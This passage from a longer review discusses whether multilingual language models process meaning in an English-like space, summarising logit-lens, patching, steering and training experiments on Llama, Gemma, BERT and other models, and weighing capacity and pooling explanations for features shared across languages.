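Murphy and Brostow also compared 23 language models, ranging from 160 million to 32 billion parameters. Agreement between models from different families rose with size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off. This plateau was measured on English words in pairs of language models, so the fraction of features that one model shares between text and pictures could still grow beyond that size. If agreement between language and vision levelled off in the same way, a model with a few billion parameters could be a reasonable guide to much larger ones.

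## Whether the shared representation is English

Even if a model represents a concept the same way in French and Chinese, that representation could resemble one language more than the others. Most models learn mainly from English text, so English is the obvious candidate. According to the English-pivot hypothesis, a model given a French question converts it into an English-like form, works out the answer and converts that back into French. Overlap scores can't test this, because French and Chinese texts would share features whether the common form was English-like or language-neutral.

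The usual argument for the hypothesis has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When a model processes another language, its middle layers decode to English words.
2. The words a layer decodes to show what the layer represents.
3. The model therefore works in English.

Good evidence supports the first premise in models trained mostly on English. The second is doubtful because the logit lens only shows which words an activation favours. Suppose a model represents smallness with the same vector in every language, and this vector gives "small" a score of 3 and "petit" a score of 2. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the scores, so "small" would be $e^{3-2}$, or about 2.7, times as likely as "petit". A researcher would see English in the middle layers even though the vector is the same in every language.

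Three claims therefore need separate evidence:

- Decodability: researchers can read English words from the middle layers.
- Output links: shared representations favour English words more strongly than words in other languages.
- Dependence: the model needs an English-like representation to work out its answer, even when the question and answer are in another language.

Stronger output links would make English words decodable even if the model didn't depend on English at all.

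### English words inside Llama 2

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested all three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). About 90 percent of Llama 2's training text was English. Only 0.13 percent was Chinese, but that was still about 2.6 billion tokens.

The researchers needed prompts with one obvious next word that clearly belonged to one language. They used three tasks:

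- Translation: the prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate.
- Repetition: the prompt has the same layout, but the model only has to repeat a Chinese word.
- Filling a gap: the prompt describes something, such as a ball, and the model supplies the missing word.

For the Chinese tests, they chose 139 words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. This let them apply the logit lens at the last token of the prompt and read off the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English translation at every layer. They ran similar tests in German, French and Russian, leaving out words that begin with the same token as their English translations.

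In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and declined, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it near the end. This happened at all three model sizes.

The researchers also measured how much of an activation bears on the choice of the next word, which they call token energy:

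$$E(h) = \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean}_{t}\,\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{t,t'}\,\cos^2(u_t, u_{t'})}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, and $u_t$ is the output matrix's vector for token $t$. The numerator measures how closely the activation lines up with the token vectors, and the denominator measures how closely those vectors line up with each other. A typical token vector would score about 1, or 100 percent. The table shows results for translation into Chinese in the 70B model. Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads probability over the vocabulary, with a maximum of about 15 bits.

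| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

The low token energy in the middle layers suggests that most of the activation is information the logit lens can't show, so Wendler and colleagues don't claim that Llama 2 translates into English. They propose that the early layers assemble the input, the middle layers represent concepts and the last layers select words in the output language. On their account, the concepts aren't English words, but they lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because the model learned mostly from English. They accept that English could be called a pivot in this looser sense.

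The repetition task shows that the English phase also depends on the task and the model's vocabulary. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose along with that of the English word, or faster. In the other languages, the English probability still tended to rise first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French words and 13 percent of the Russian ones. The researchers suggest that the English phase is weaker when a language has its own tokens for whole words.

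### Nouns, verbs and grammar words

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) go further, claiming that models make their main decisions about meaning in a space centred on English. They studied sentences that the models wrote freely instead of single-word answers. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its middle layers as it wrote the corresponding French nouns, but no English equivalents appeared for grammar words such as "du" and "le".

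To measure this more widely, they had each of four models generate 720 sentences. For every word, they decoded a list of English words from the model's layers and gave it to GPT-4o. If the list contained an exact translation or a close synonym, they counted the word as routed through English. The table shows the results for Mandarin.

| Model | Words routed through English |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% |
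| Mixtral 8x22B | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 41% |

Some matches must be accidental, since GPT-4o looked for the best candidate in a list. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch and English, are impossible to classify.

Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but in Llama and Aya, prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did. This counts against the simplest version of the pivot hypothesis, in which the model composes an English sentence and then translates it, because that sentence would need grammar words too. However, the scoring may partly explain the contrast. For example, the French "du" has no single-word English equivalent, so a match is harder to find than for "lac" ("lake").

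Schut and colleagues suggest that training on more languages reduces routing through English. They also suggest that larger models route less because they have more room for separate representations, but their results don't fit this well. Aya has the lowest score, although it has half as many parameters as Llama. Mixtral has a higher score than Llama despite having more parameters in total, though it uses only some of them for each token.

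### Different probes find different languages

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested the second premise by applying several methods to the same activations. If the language of a middle layer were a plain fact about the model, the methods should agree on it. They compared the plain logit lens with two others in particular:

- The tuned lens adjusts the activation before decoding it, using a transformation trained to predict the final layer's activation.
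- The cluster method ignores the vocabulary. It records the model's activations on text in each language, fits a statistical cluster to each set and finds which cluster a new activation most resembles.

One test used 882 exam questions in ten languages other than English. The researchers generated short continuations from the middle and late layers through each lens, then classified them with a language-identification program. For the cluster method, they used the activations directly.

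The plain logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the tuned lens and the clusters, which both mostly favoured the language of the question. In Llama 3.1, the plain lens still gave a strong English signal in layers where the clusters already pointed to the question's language. In OLMo 2, which was trained mainly on English, the clusters separated the languages at almost every layer.

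Bayazit and colleagues conclude that these methods measure different aspects of multilingual processing and that none of them directly reveals an internal working language. They don't say which method is right, because there is no known correct answer to check against. Each method has an obvious weakness. The tuned lens learns to reproduce the final output, so it could hide a real intermediate step in English, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The clusters could reflect script or other properties of the input text instead of the form in which the model works out its answer.

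Researchers can still read English words with the plain lens, but the result undermines the inference that the model therefore computes in English. Two other studies weaken that inference further.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted one lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same activations of Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top words for every prompt. Refitting a lens on more text in the same language changed the top word for at most 10 percent of prompts.

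He and colleagues also broke down each word's score into contributions from features shared by many words. At one layer, the same feature contributed most to the top word under both lenses in up to 78 percent of prompts. The lenses could therefore pick words in different languages for largely the same reason. The plain logit lens isn't fitted to any text, so this problem doesn't apply to it directly, but the experiment shows that the language of a decoded word can reveal little about the representation behind it.

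Decoding can also miss information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a task when added to its activations. In one Llama model, a vector for naming a country's capital produced the right answer 88 percent of the time, but the logit lens and the tuned lens each decoded the answer in only about 6 percent of cases. A layer that decodes to English could likewise contain French or language-neutral information that affects the answer but that the lens misses.

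### Averaging a concept over languages

Researchers can use activation patching to study shared concepts without decoding the middle layers. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used it in *Separating Tongue from Thought* to test whether Llama 2 7B represents a concept separately from the language used to express it.

They began with two translation prompts that differed in both respects. One asked the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time. The result depended on the layer:

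- Up to layer 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese.
- From about layer 12 to 16, it answered "lemon" in Italian.
- In later layers, it answered "book" in Italian.

The output language therefore reaches the last token before the concept does. The researchers saw two possible explanations. The model might represent the concept and the language separately, or it might translate a French version of each concept into a Chinese one by a route specific to that pair of languages.

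To choose between these, they averaged the activations for one concept over several languages. If each activation is a concept part plus a language part, the average is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i = z_{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\text{language }i}$$

Averaging keeps the concept part and blends the language parts. The model should still translate the word correctly if it can use the concept part by itself. If concept and language are inseparable, the average should be a mix of the German, Dutch and Chinese versions that the model can't translate by any route.

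Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations at the last token of the word for "book" across prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They then inserted the average in place of the activation for "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. The model output "book" in Chinese, and it gave the correct word a higher probability than when the activation came from a single prompt. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages didn't improve the result this way, so the gain seems to come from combining languages. The researchers compare it to a majority vote in which each language's errors cancel out.

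The model could also write definitions from an averaged activation. These matched dictionary definitions about as well as, or slightly better than, those it wrote when prompted with the word itself. These tests used simple, mostly concrete nouns, so they don't show how the model represents concepts that are hard to translate.

This experiment is strong evidence that the model uses a common representation, but it can't show that the representation is neutral between languages. If Llama 2 converted all five words into the same English-like form for "book", the average would preserve that form and the experiment would succeed just as well. The average included no English prompts, but that doesn't rule out this possibility, because under the English-pivot hypothesis the model creates the English-like form itself.

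In the first patching experiment, Llama 2 7B's activation contained information about the language of the answer from about layer 12. Yet Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens on the same model and decoded English words in the second half of its layers. An activation can therefore decode to English while also containing the information that the answer should be in another language.

### English as a default output language

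*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) suggests a different source for the English signal. In the main experiment, the researchers looked for sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. The sentence has the same meaning in both cases. They then copied the activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time.

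A successful transfer could carry the meaning of the sentence or only the language of the answer. To tell these apart, the researchers also copied activations from unrelated sentences and averages over many sentences. Only the activation from the matching sentence contains the right meaning. The model has 34 layers, and the effects appeared in this order:

1. At layers 15 and 16, activations from prompts asking for English switched most of the model's answers to English. An activation from an unrelated sentence worked just as well as the matching one.
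2. At layer 17, only the matching activation also improved the content. In a separate test with multiple-choice questions, it raised accuracy from 22 percent at layer 16 to 71 percent at layer 17. An activation from an unrelated question left accuracy near 25 percent, the level expected from guessing.
3. The choice among other languages mostly came at layers 22 to 24, and was harder to change. Copying switched 44 percent of Khmer answers to Chinese, but only 12 percent of Norwegian answers to Swedish.

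The researchers found the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, although the English switch was more gradual in Llama. They interpret the early signal as a sign that the model prepares to answer in English by default, then adds the content, and later switches to another language if the prompt requires one.

A language-neutral concept combined with a signal to write in English would decode to an English word, and later layers could change only the signal. This would explain the decoded English words even if the model never translates into English.

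The patching doesn't quite show that English is a default. The activations that switched answers to English came from prompts that asked for English, so they may have carried an instruction to use English rather than a default. The later timing for most other languages supports the default reading. But in Llama 2 7B, Dumas and colleagues could transfer Italian as the output language before they could transfer the concept, so other output languages aren't always set late. Either way, the early signal in Gemma is about which language to write in. It works equally well when copied from an unrelated sentence, so it can't be an English version of the sentence's meaning.

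Another experiment points to a preference for English in the output. Schut and colleagues mixed a model's activations for the same question in two languages, such as the English and Dutch versions of a question about Canada's capital:

$$h = \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

Accuracy on the mixtures generally fell between the model's accuracy in the two languages, which suggests that both versions represent the fact compatibly. The models were most likely to answer in English. Shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more direct links to English output words. These results are the best evidence for the claim about output links.

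### Models trained on more balanced text

If English is prominent because of the training data, a different mix of languages should change what researchers can decode. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues tested this in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) with three models of similar size: Llama 3.1 8B, trained mostly on English; Aya 23 8B, trained on a more balanced mix of 23 languages; and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on Chinese. They applied the logit lens during 54 word-translation tasks and tracked the probability of the correct word in 13 languages.

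When the models translated from English into Chinese, Llama's layers mostly decoded to English until near the end. Chinese-LLaMA decoded to Chinese across most layers. In Aya, words in several languages became decodable between layers 20 and 27. English was still the strongest of these languages, but they also included Japanese, which wasn't part of the task.

Across all tasks, Aya's pattern differed significantly from Llama's for 8 of the 13 languages. Which languages were decodable depended more on the output language than on the input language. This fits the idea that decoding partly shows what the model is preparing to write.

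Aya's strong English signal in the English-to-Chinese example is hard to interpret because the English word is already in the prompt. A test by Bayazit and colleagues avoids this problem by excluding English as both the source and the target language. In that test too, English was a weaker competitor in Aya 23 8B than in Llama 2 7B, and it was weaker still in Apertus 8B, the most multilingual of the three.

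Chinese-LLaMA began as Llama 2, whose middle layers decode to English, and further training on Chinese changed the decodable language. The developers also added about 20,000 tokens to its vocabulary, so part of the change may come from having more whole Chinese words to decode. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found a milder effect for Japanese: Qwen-3 switched to English at an earlier layer than two models adapted to Japanese.

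Models trained on other language mixes fit the same pattern. Wu and colleagues found that Baichuan-2, a Chinese-developed model, leans towards Chinese, while BLOOM leans towards no single language. Harrasse and colleagues found that shared representations form even in models trained without English. Sharing therefore doesn't require English, although a model trained mainly on English could still come to depend on it.

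### Whether answers depend on English

The best evidence that a model depends on English would be that its French answers get worse when researchers remove an English component from its activations. Most available experiments are less direct.

Schut and colleagues use steering experiments to argue that the shared representation depends on English. For each of 72 words, they made steering vectors from sentences in five languages and used them to push a model towards writing about that word. To get Dutch sentences about animals, for example, they added a vector for animals and another for Dutch. They counted a success when the model used the intended word without producing repetition or nonsense.

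The vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. The researchers reason that vectors from every language would work equally well if the concept space were neutral.

The better performance of English steering vectors doesn't necessarily mean that the shared space is centred on English. Models know English best, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a concept that all languages share. Averaging vectors over several languages improved the result, which shows that the single-language estimates contain errors. English words are also split into pieces less often. In Llama's vocabulary, the words in the steering study averaged 1.4 tokens in English and 2.1 in German. Vectors for the same concept were similar across languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. A fairer test would compare English vectors with vectors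 averaged over several other languages. If the English vectors still worked better, the case for an English-centred space would be stronger.

*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* provides evidence more directly tied to the model's answers. When the researchers decoded the middle layers during multiple-choice questions, they could identify the correct choice more accurately and steadily from the English versions of the answers than from the versions in the question's language. Pushing activations away from English made answers less consistent between languages and clearly less accurate. This suggests the models use something in the English direction. To rule out general damage to the activations, however, researchers would need to show that an equally strong push in an unrelated direction does less harm.

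Removing English more selectively may be difficult. In Gemma 3 4B, copying whole activations switched 76 to 97 percent of answers to English. *Language Defaults Before Content* reports that small sets of sparse autoencoder features didn't reproduce the switch, leaving English at 0 to 5 percent of answers. So if deleting a few "English features" had no effect on French answers, that wouldn't show that the model works without English. The English signal did behave like a single direction in the activations, so subtracting that direction while the model answers French questions would be a better test.

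Some models depend on English when they translate as an explicit step. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Many used a translation tool to put the task into English before planning. When the researchers removed this tool and accounted for differences in length, three of four models became less consistent across languages. The fourth, which had translated least, did not. But this explicit translation doesn't show that a model also translates within its layers.

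### What changes with size

The three Llama 2 models offer the clearest comparison for decodability because their training data is very similar. The English phase looks much the same in the 70B model as in the 7B one. By contrast, larger Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models tended to favour answers in the question's language, while smaller ones favoured English.

The prompts may explain part of this conflict. In the Gemma and Qwen tests, the prompt listed the answer choices in the question's language, so a model could make those words decodable by copying them. Copying also weakened the English phase in Llama 2 when the task was to repeat a Chinese word. If larger models copy from the prompt at an earlier layer, they would appear to rely less on English even if they represent meaning in the same way as smaller models. Running the single-word prompts on Gemma and Qwen would test this.

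The lens itself may also behave differently in larger models. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) compared the plain logit lens with trained lenses in models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B. As the models grew, the plain lens agreed less with the trained ones on how to rank attention heads by importance, although it still found the most important heads. That task didn't involve language choice, but the result is a reason for caution about any size trend based only on the plain lens. The direct comparison of language probes doesn't help establish a size trend, because Bayazit and colleagues only tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

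None of these studies measures how output links change with size, though the data would be fairly easy to collect. For each shared feature, a researcher could subtract its effect on a French word's score from its effect on the score of the English translation, then compare the average difference across a family of models. If the difference stayed constant while the middle layers became less English, something other than output links would have to explain the change.

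Steering towards English helped the smaller Gemma and Qwen models more than the larger ones, but this is only weak evidence that dependence on English falls with size. Such a fall would not necessarily mean that larger models keep their languages more separate. The averaging experiment worked in both Llama 2 7B and 70B, so the larger model can still use a concept representation drawn from several languages.

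## Why shared features form, and what capacity has to do with it

Language models learn to predict the next token, a task that doesn't directly reward using one feature for "small", "petit" and their Chinese equivalent. The two main arguments for why models share features anyway lead to opposite predictions about how sharing changes with model size.

The pooling argument is about evidence:

1. A shared feature learns from text in every language, so it becomes more accurate than separate copies would.
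2. Discovering what languages have in common takes several layers and a lot of training.
3. Larger models have more layers and usually train on more text.

If this is right, sharing should grow with size.

The capacity argument is about room:

1. Storing a concept once takes less room than storing it separately for each language.
2. A small model has to economise, while a large one can afford separate features.

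If models share features across languages because they have limited capacity, larger models should share less. Suppose a model has to represent 10,000 concepts in five languages, which would take 50,000 separate features or 10,000 shared ones. A model with room for 20,000 features would have to share, but one with room for 100,000 could use separate features for each language.

The capacity argument doesn't explain why a model with room for separate features would learn them. A large model may still learn shared features if they help it predict text better.

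### Fake-English in small BERT models

The capacity argument comes from experiments on BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in hidden words. One version, trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, represented translations similarly even though its training data didn't mark which sentences matched. *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality* (Dufter and Schütze, 2020) suggested that this happened because the model had too few parameters to handle each language separately.

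To test this, they took an English New Testament of about 228,000 words and made a copy in which every token had a different identifying number. The copy, which they called Fake-English, has the same grammar and content as the original but shares no tokens with it. They then trained models of two sizes on both versions. The small model had fewer than a million parameters, and the large one roughly 90 million. Both had 12 layers, so the large model was wider but not deeper.

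They scored each model by how often a word or sentence was closest to its own translation, with 1 meaning always. They also removed some of the links that BERT normally has between languages:

- Positions: BERT adds a vector to each token to mark its place in the sentence, and normally uses the same vectors for every language.
- Special tokens: all languages normally share a few markers, such as the one that replaces a hidden word.
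- Random words: training sometimes replaces a word with a random one, which can come from another language.

| Links removed | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Positions | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The large model scored lower in every case, as expected from the capacity argument. But with all the links in place, the difference was modest and came entirely from matching single words. The large model matched sentences at least as well as the small one. Extra capacity lowered scores most when the languages had few of these links.

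The timing of the sharing is harder to explain with the capacity argument. In the small model, sharing rose while predictions on new text were still improving. In the large model, most of it appeared after the model had begun to overfit, fitting the training text more closely but predicting new text less well. A model with enough room to memorise its training text isn't short of parameters, so something other than a shortage probably caused the sharing.

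The two models also used different learning rates, which could have affected the comparison. Dufter and Schütze repeated some of their other tests on Wikipedia text in English, German and Hindi, but only with the standard-sized BERT, so they didn't test the effect of capacity on real languages.

### Whether large models have room to spare

Whether a model has spare capacity depends on how much text it has to learn from. The large BERT model had almost 200 parameters per word of training text, while the 12-layer models that Harrasse and colleagues trained had one parameter per 20 tokens. Relative to its training text, the BERT model was thousands of times larger.

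Developers usually increase the amount of training text along with the number of parameters, so a larger model doesn't necessarily have more parameters per token. Dufter and Schütze acknowledge that it would be difficult to build a model with too many parameters for 104 Wikipedias. They also discuss the opposite problem, the curse of multilinguality, in which a model with a fixed number of parameters eventually gets worse at its languages as more are added. A model can therefore have either too much or too little capacity for good multilingual representations.

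*LiveCLKTBench* (2025), a benchmark for knowledge transfer between languages, found that larger models transferred more knowledge than smaller ones in every model family tested, although the gains shrank as the models grew. The improvement was clear for questions about films and sports but small for music, where scores were already high. These results suggest that larger models don't keep their languages apart, since that should make knowledge learned in one language less available in others as size increases.

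Better transfer counts against the strong form of the capacity argument, though it doesn't prove that larger models share more features, since they may also be better at translating what they know. A weaker form could still be true, in which large models add features for the details of each language while keeping the shared ones. This could help explain why the middle layers of some larger Gemma and Qwen models lean towards the language of the question.

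### What makes a model separate its languages

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, tested the effect of model size directly and found that other factors mattered more. They trained small transformers on invented facts about where and when people were born and died, expressed in two invented languages. The languages shared names, cities and years but no other words. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. They then tested whether a model could complete a fact in a language in which that fact had never appeared.

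The models recalled more than 99 percent of facts in the language they had learned them in. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent. To see why, the researchers measured how similarly each model represented the same fact in the two languages:

$$U = \text{mean}\left[\frac{\text{sim}(X,Y)}{\text{sim}(X,X)}\right]$$

Here $X$ is the set of activations for a fact in one language, $Y$ is the set for the same fact in the other, and sim is their average cosine similarity. A score of 1 means that changing the language makes no more difference than rewording the fact within one language. Across training runs, this score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy in the other language.

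Most of the models had about 2 million parameters. Models with a tenth or ten times as many gave much the same results, which fits neither the pooling argument nor the capacity argument. However, the largest models had only about 20 million parameters, and the task required only recalling single facts.

Two properties of the training text did make a difference. The first was informativeness, which is how much the language of a sentence helps to predict its content. Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does, so recognising Spanish helps a model guess the city. The researchers added the same new facts to the training data in two ways, one that made each city or year equally common in both languages and one that increased the existing differences. Models trained on the balanced version transferred more facts between languages, even when no fact appeared in both.

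The second was extractability, meaning how easily a model can recognise the language. Transfer improved when the researchers split the text into single letters instead of whole words, which made the two languages harder to distinguish. It got worse when they put one language in capitals, which made the languages easier to distinguish but didn't change the facts.

Blum and colleagues argue that models separate languages when they learn to recognise the language before they learn the facts. Telling Greek from English takes almost no capacity, because the alphabets differ. On this account, a small model can separate its languages as easily as a large one.

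Size could still have an indirect effect through vocabulary. A larger vocabulary can include more tokens that belong to only one language, which makes languages easier to recognise. In four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, answers in a language tended to be more consistent with answers in English when the language shared more tokens with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. This may be partly because languages that share many tokens with English, such as Spanish, also have more training text and more similar grammar.

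### Similar structure without joint training

The pooling argument assumes that languages have a common structure for a model to discover. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models each trained on only one language. Separate models can't save capacity by sharing parameters, so any similarity between them must have another cause.

The researchers used Goldfish models in nine languages, which have the same design but separate vocabularies and training text. A check found at most 0.1 percent English in the other languages' training text. For each pair of models, they compared how the two arranged the same set of translated sentences, using a score that ignores rotation. On one set of sentences, the average score was 0.78 for correctly paired translations and 0.17 for shuffled pairs.

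They then looked for a rotation that would turn one model's activations into another's. Without the rotation, the sentence with the closest activations in the other model was the correct translation 0.2 percent of the time. After they fitted a rotation on about 4,000 sentence pairs, the closest match was correct for 89 percent of new sentences. More flexible transformations did worse on this test.

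The rotation also carried facts from one model to another. The researchers took the English model's activation for a country, rotated it, and inserted it into the German model as it processed a prompt about a different country's capital. This made the first country's capital a more likely answer in 85 percent of cases. Across five languages, the success rate ranged from 66 to 85 percent, compared with 76 to 98 percent when the inserted activation came from the same model and about 50 percent for random activations. These rates count every case where the answer became more likely, so the model's top answer didn't always change.

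These results support the premise that languages have a common structure, and they fit the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. But languages can have similar structure without sharing features. Even a single model could represent English and Chinese in separate regions that have similar layouts but use different directions. To produce shared features, joint training therefore has to align the languages as well as learn their structure. The links that Dufter and Schütze removed from BERT may help align them by providing common reference points.

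How well two languages line up also depends on their grammar. In the Goldfish models, the score was 0.81 for English and French but only 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, and differences in sentence structure were the strongest predictor. Dufter and Schütze tested a more extreme difference by reversing the word order of Fake-English. The small BERT model's score fell from 0.70 to 0.01, even though it could still predict the reversed text about as well. On real text, reversing German lowered the accuracy of transfer from English to German from 57 to 41 percent (chance is 33 percent), but barely affected transfer to Hindi.

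BERT marks each word's absolute position in the sentence, which may have made reversing the word order especially disruptive. Dufter and Schütze suggest that marking relative positions could help, and many newer models mark positions this way.

The Goldfish study provides little evidence about the effect of parameter count. Similarity rose with every increase in training text, from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes. The models had 39 million parameters at the first two levels and 125 million at the last two, so two of the three increases involved no change in size. The study also compared five models with about a billion parameters each, built by different groups. The average score was 0.71 for correct translations and 0.18 for shuffled ones. These models differ from the Goldfish models in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of size.

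### Depth and the shared middle layers

The pooling argument also assumes that a model needs depth to find the common structure. The 12-layer models that Harrasse and colleagues trained had a distinct shared middle and their 4-layer models did not, but depth wasn't the only difference:

| | 12-layer models | 4-layer models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 177.6 million | 68.5 million |
| Training text | Web text | Translated children's stories |
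| Amount of text | 3.55 billion tokens | 1.37 billion tokens |
| English share of text | 90, 70, 50, 20 or 0% | 90, 70, 50 or 20% |
| Evenness of features across languages | Low, then high, then lower | Similar in every layer |

The researchers split the non-English text equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. When English made up 90 percent of the text, each of the other languages made up only 2.5 percent, or fewer than 90 million tokens. Even then, the middle layers had the most evenly shared features.

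In the model trained without English, each of the other four languages made up a quarter of the text. Its evenness score rose and fell in the same way as in the other 12-layer models, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that sharing in the middle layers is a property of the architecture and doesn't depend on a dominant language. The claim about a dominant language is well supported, but the claim about the architecture is too strong, because the reversed-language experiment shows that an architecture that can share features may not do so if the languages are hard to line up.

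The flat curve in the 4-layer models is also limited evidence that they share less, because it shows only that sharing wasn't concentrated in the middle layers.

The scoring method may also have contributed. For the main 12-layer results, the researchers scored each feature on the 100 text sequences where it was most active, but for the 4-layer models they report a score based on a general sample of text. In the 12-layer models, the two scores differed most in the earliest layers, where the general score was higher because features for one token also fired on unrelated tokens. Higher scores in the early layers could hide a rise from the first layer to the middle, especially in a model with only four layers.

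An earlier, independent study of BERT, which Dufter and Schütze summarise, found that a model needed to be deep to become multilingual, while the number of attention heads made little difference.

Depth and width could therefore have opposite effects on sharing. Extra layers would favour sharing if the pooling argument is right, while extra width would give a model more room for language-specific features if the capacity argument is right. Larger models usually have more of both, so the net effect could vary between model families. Researchers could separate the two effects by training one set of models that differ only in depth and another that differ only in width, all on the same multilingual text.

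Parameter count is a particularly poor guide to depth or width in small multilingual models. In the 12-layer models, about 92 million of the 178 million parameters are in the table that converts tokens into vectors. Doubling the vocabulary would make such a model about 50 percent larger without adding layers or widening them.

### Translations, language balance and tokens

If models learn shared features by working out which expressions mean the same thing, training them on translations should help. Leino and Tiedemann (2026) tested this in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* with four models of 1.4 billion parameters each. Each model was trained on 200 billion tokens, 80 percent in English and 20 percent in Finnish, two unrelated languages. The only intended difference was the share of the training text made up of paired translations,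 which was 0, 1, 2 or 5 percent.

The four finished models were almost equally aligned, each with a peak correlation of about 0.7 in the middle layers. In each model, nearly 40 percent of neurons were almost useless for telling English from Finnish. The models trained with translations had 3 to 8 percent fewer neurons that clearly favoured one language, but each setting had only one training run, so this difference could be noise.

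Training on translations may have helped early on. The researchers steered the models to continue English stories in Finnish and rated how well the continuations fitted. During the first fifth of training, the model trained on the most translations did best relative to its ordinary Finnish writing, and the model trained on none did worst. The advantage later disappeared.

This seems to conflict with smaller experiments. When Dufter and Schütze gave English and Fake-English different halves of the New Testament, the small model's score fell from 0.70 to 0.25. In the invented-language experiments, stating more facts in both languages also improved transfer.

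The amount of text probably explains much of the difference. Half of the New Testament contains about 114,000 words, and many of its events don't appear in the other half. Billions of words of English and Finnish web text cover many of the same subjects without being translations of each other. In all four English-Finnish models, 5 percent of the text also came from the translation collections, to keep the subject matter similar. Even the model with no paired translations may have learned from both versions of some sentences, though they weren't presented together.

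Leino and Tiedemann suggest that limited capacity may be one reason their models shared representations without translations. They didn't vary the size of the models, so this remains a hypothesis. Another possible explanation is that the two languages have similar structure.

The balance between languages may matter more than translations do. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) compared models trained on two languages with models trained on one, to test directly whether pooling improves performance. It used copies of English similar to Fake-English, and also real English and French. When the two languages had equal amounts of text and no tokens in common, the bilingual models benefited little from learning both. When one language had much more text, the bilingual models did better than the single-language models.

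A plausible explanation is that the smaller language can reuse well-developed features from the larger one. With the copied languages, the improvement came with more similar representations. That link was less clear for English and French, so the improvement there may have had a different source. The results also show that the first premise of the pooling argument, that learning several languages together helps, doesn't always hold.

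A language can also fail to benefit from a shared feature the model has already learned. Harrasse and colleagues gave their models the prompt *The opposite of "men" is* in five languages. In the model trained on 90 percent English, a group of features for men and women was active in most languages but not in Arabic, and the model got the Arabic answer wrong. In models trained on 50 percent English or less, the group was active in Arabic too.

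When the researchers added the missing features to the Arabic computation, the model gave the correct answer, which suggests that later layers could use the shared features once active. But strengthening features related to women might push the model towards the word "women" anyway, and the researchers tried a range of strengths to find one that worked.

Part of the problem is how the model splits Arabic words. The researchers trained the tokenizer on equal amounts of all five languages, but Arabic words still averaged 1.97 tokens, compared with 1.53 in English, and the pieces often didn't match meaningful parts of words. Languages whose words were split into more tokens tended to have weaker connections from those tokens to the relevant shared features (correlation −0.82). The early layers had to reassemble the words first. A larger model with more layers might do this more easily, and so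 make better use of features that a smaller model also has.

### How sharing develops during training

Shared features can keep developing after a model's performance stops improving. *Crosscoding Through Time* examined BLOOM-1B after 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion tokens of training. It used a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for several versions of a model, so that researchers can follow a feature across versions.

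They measured how much each feature helped the model choose the right verb form, then calculated what share of that effect occurred at each stage:

$$r_c = \frac{|e_c|}{|e_1| + |e_2| + |e_3|}$$

Here $e_c$ is the estimated effect of removing the feature at stage $c$. A feature that matters equally throughout has a value of about 0.33 at each stage. The table gives four examples.

| The feature responds to | Languages | 6 billion | 55 billion | 341 billion |
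|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main verbs | English | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Words for a boss, such as "chief" and "jefe" | Five | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Relative pronouns, such as "who" and "que" | Five | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Names and identifiers | Six | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

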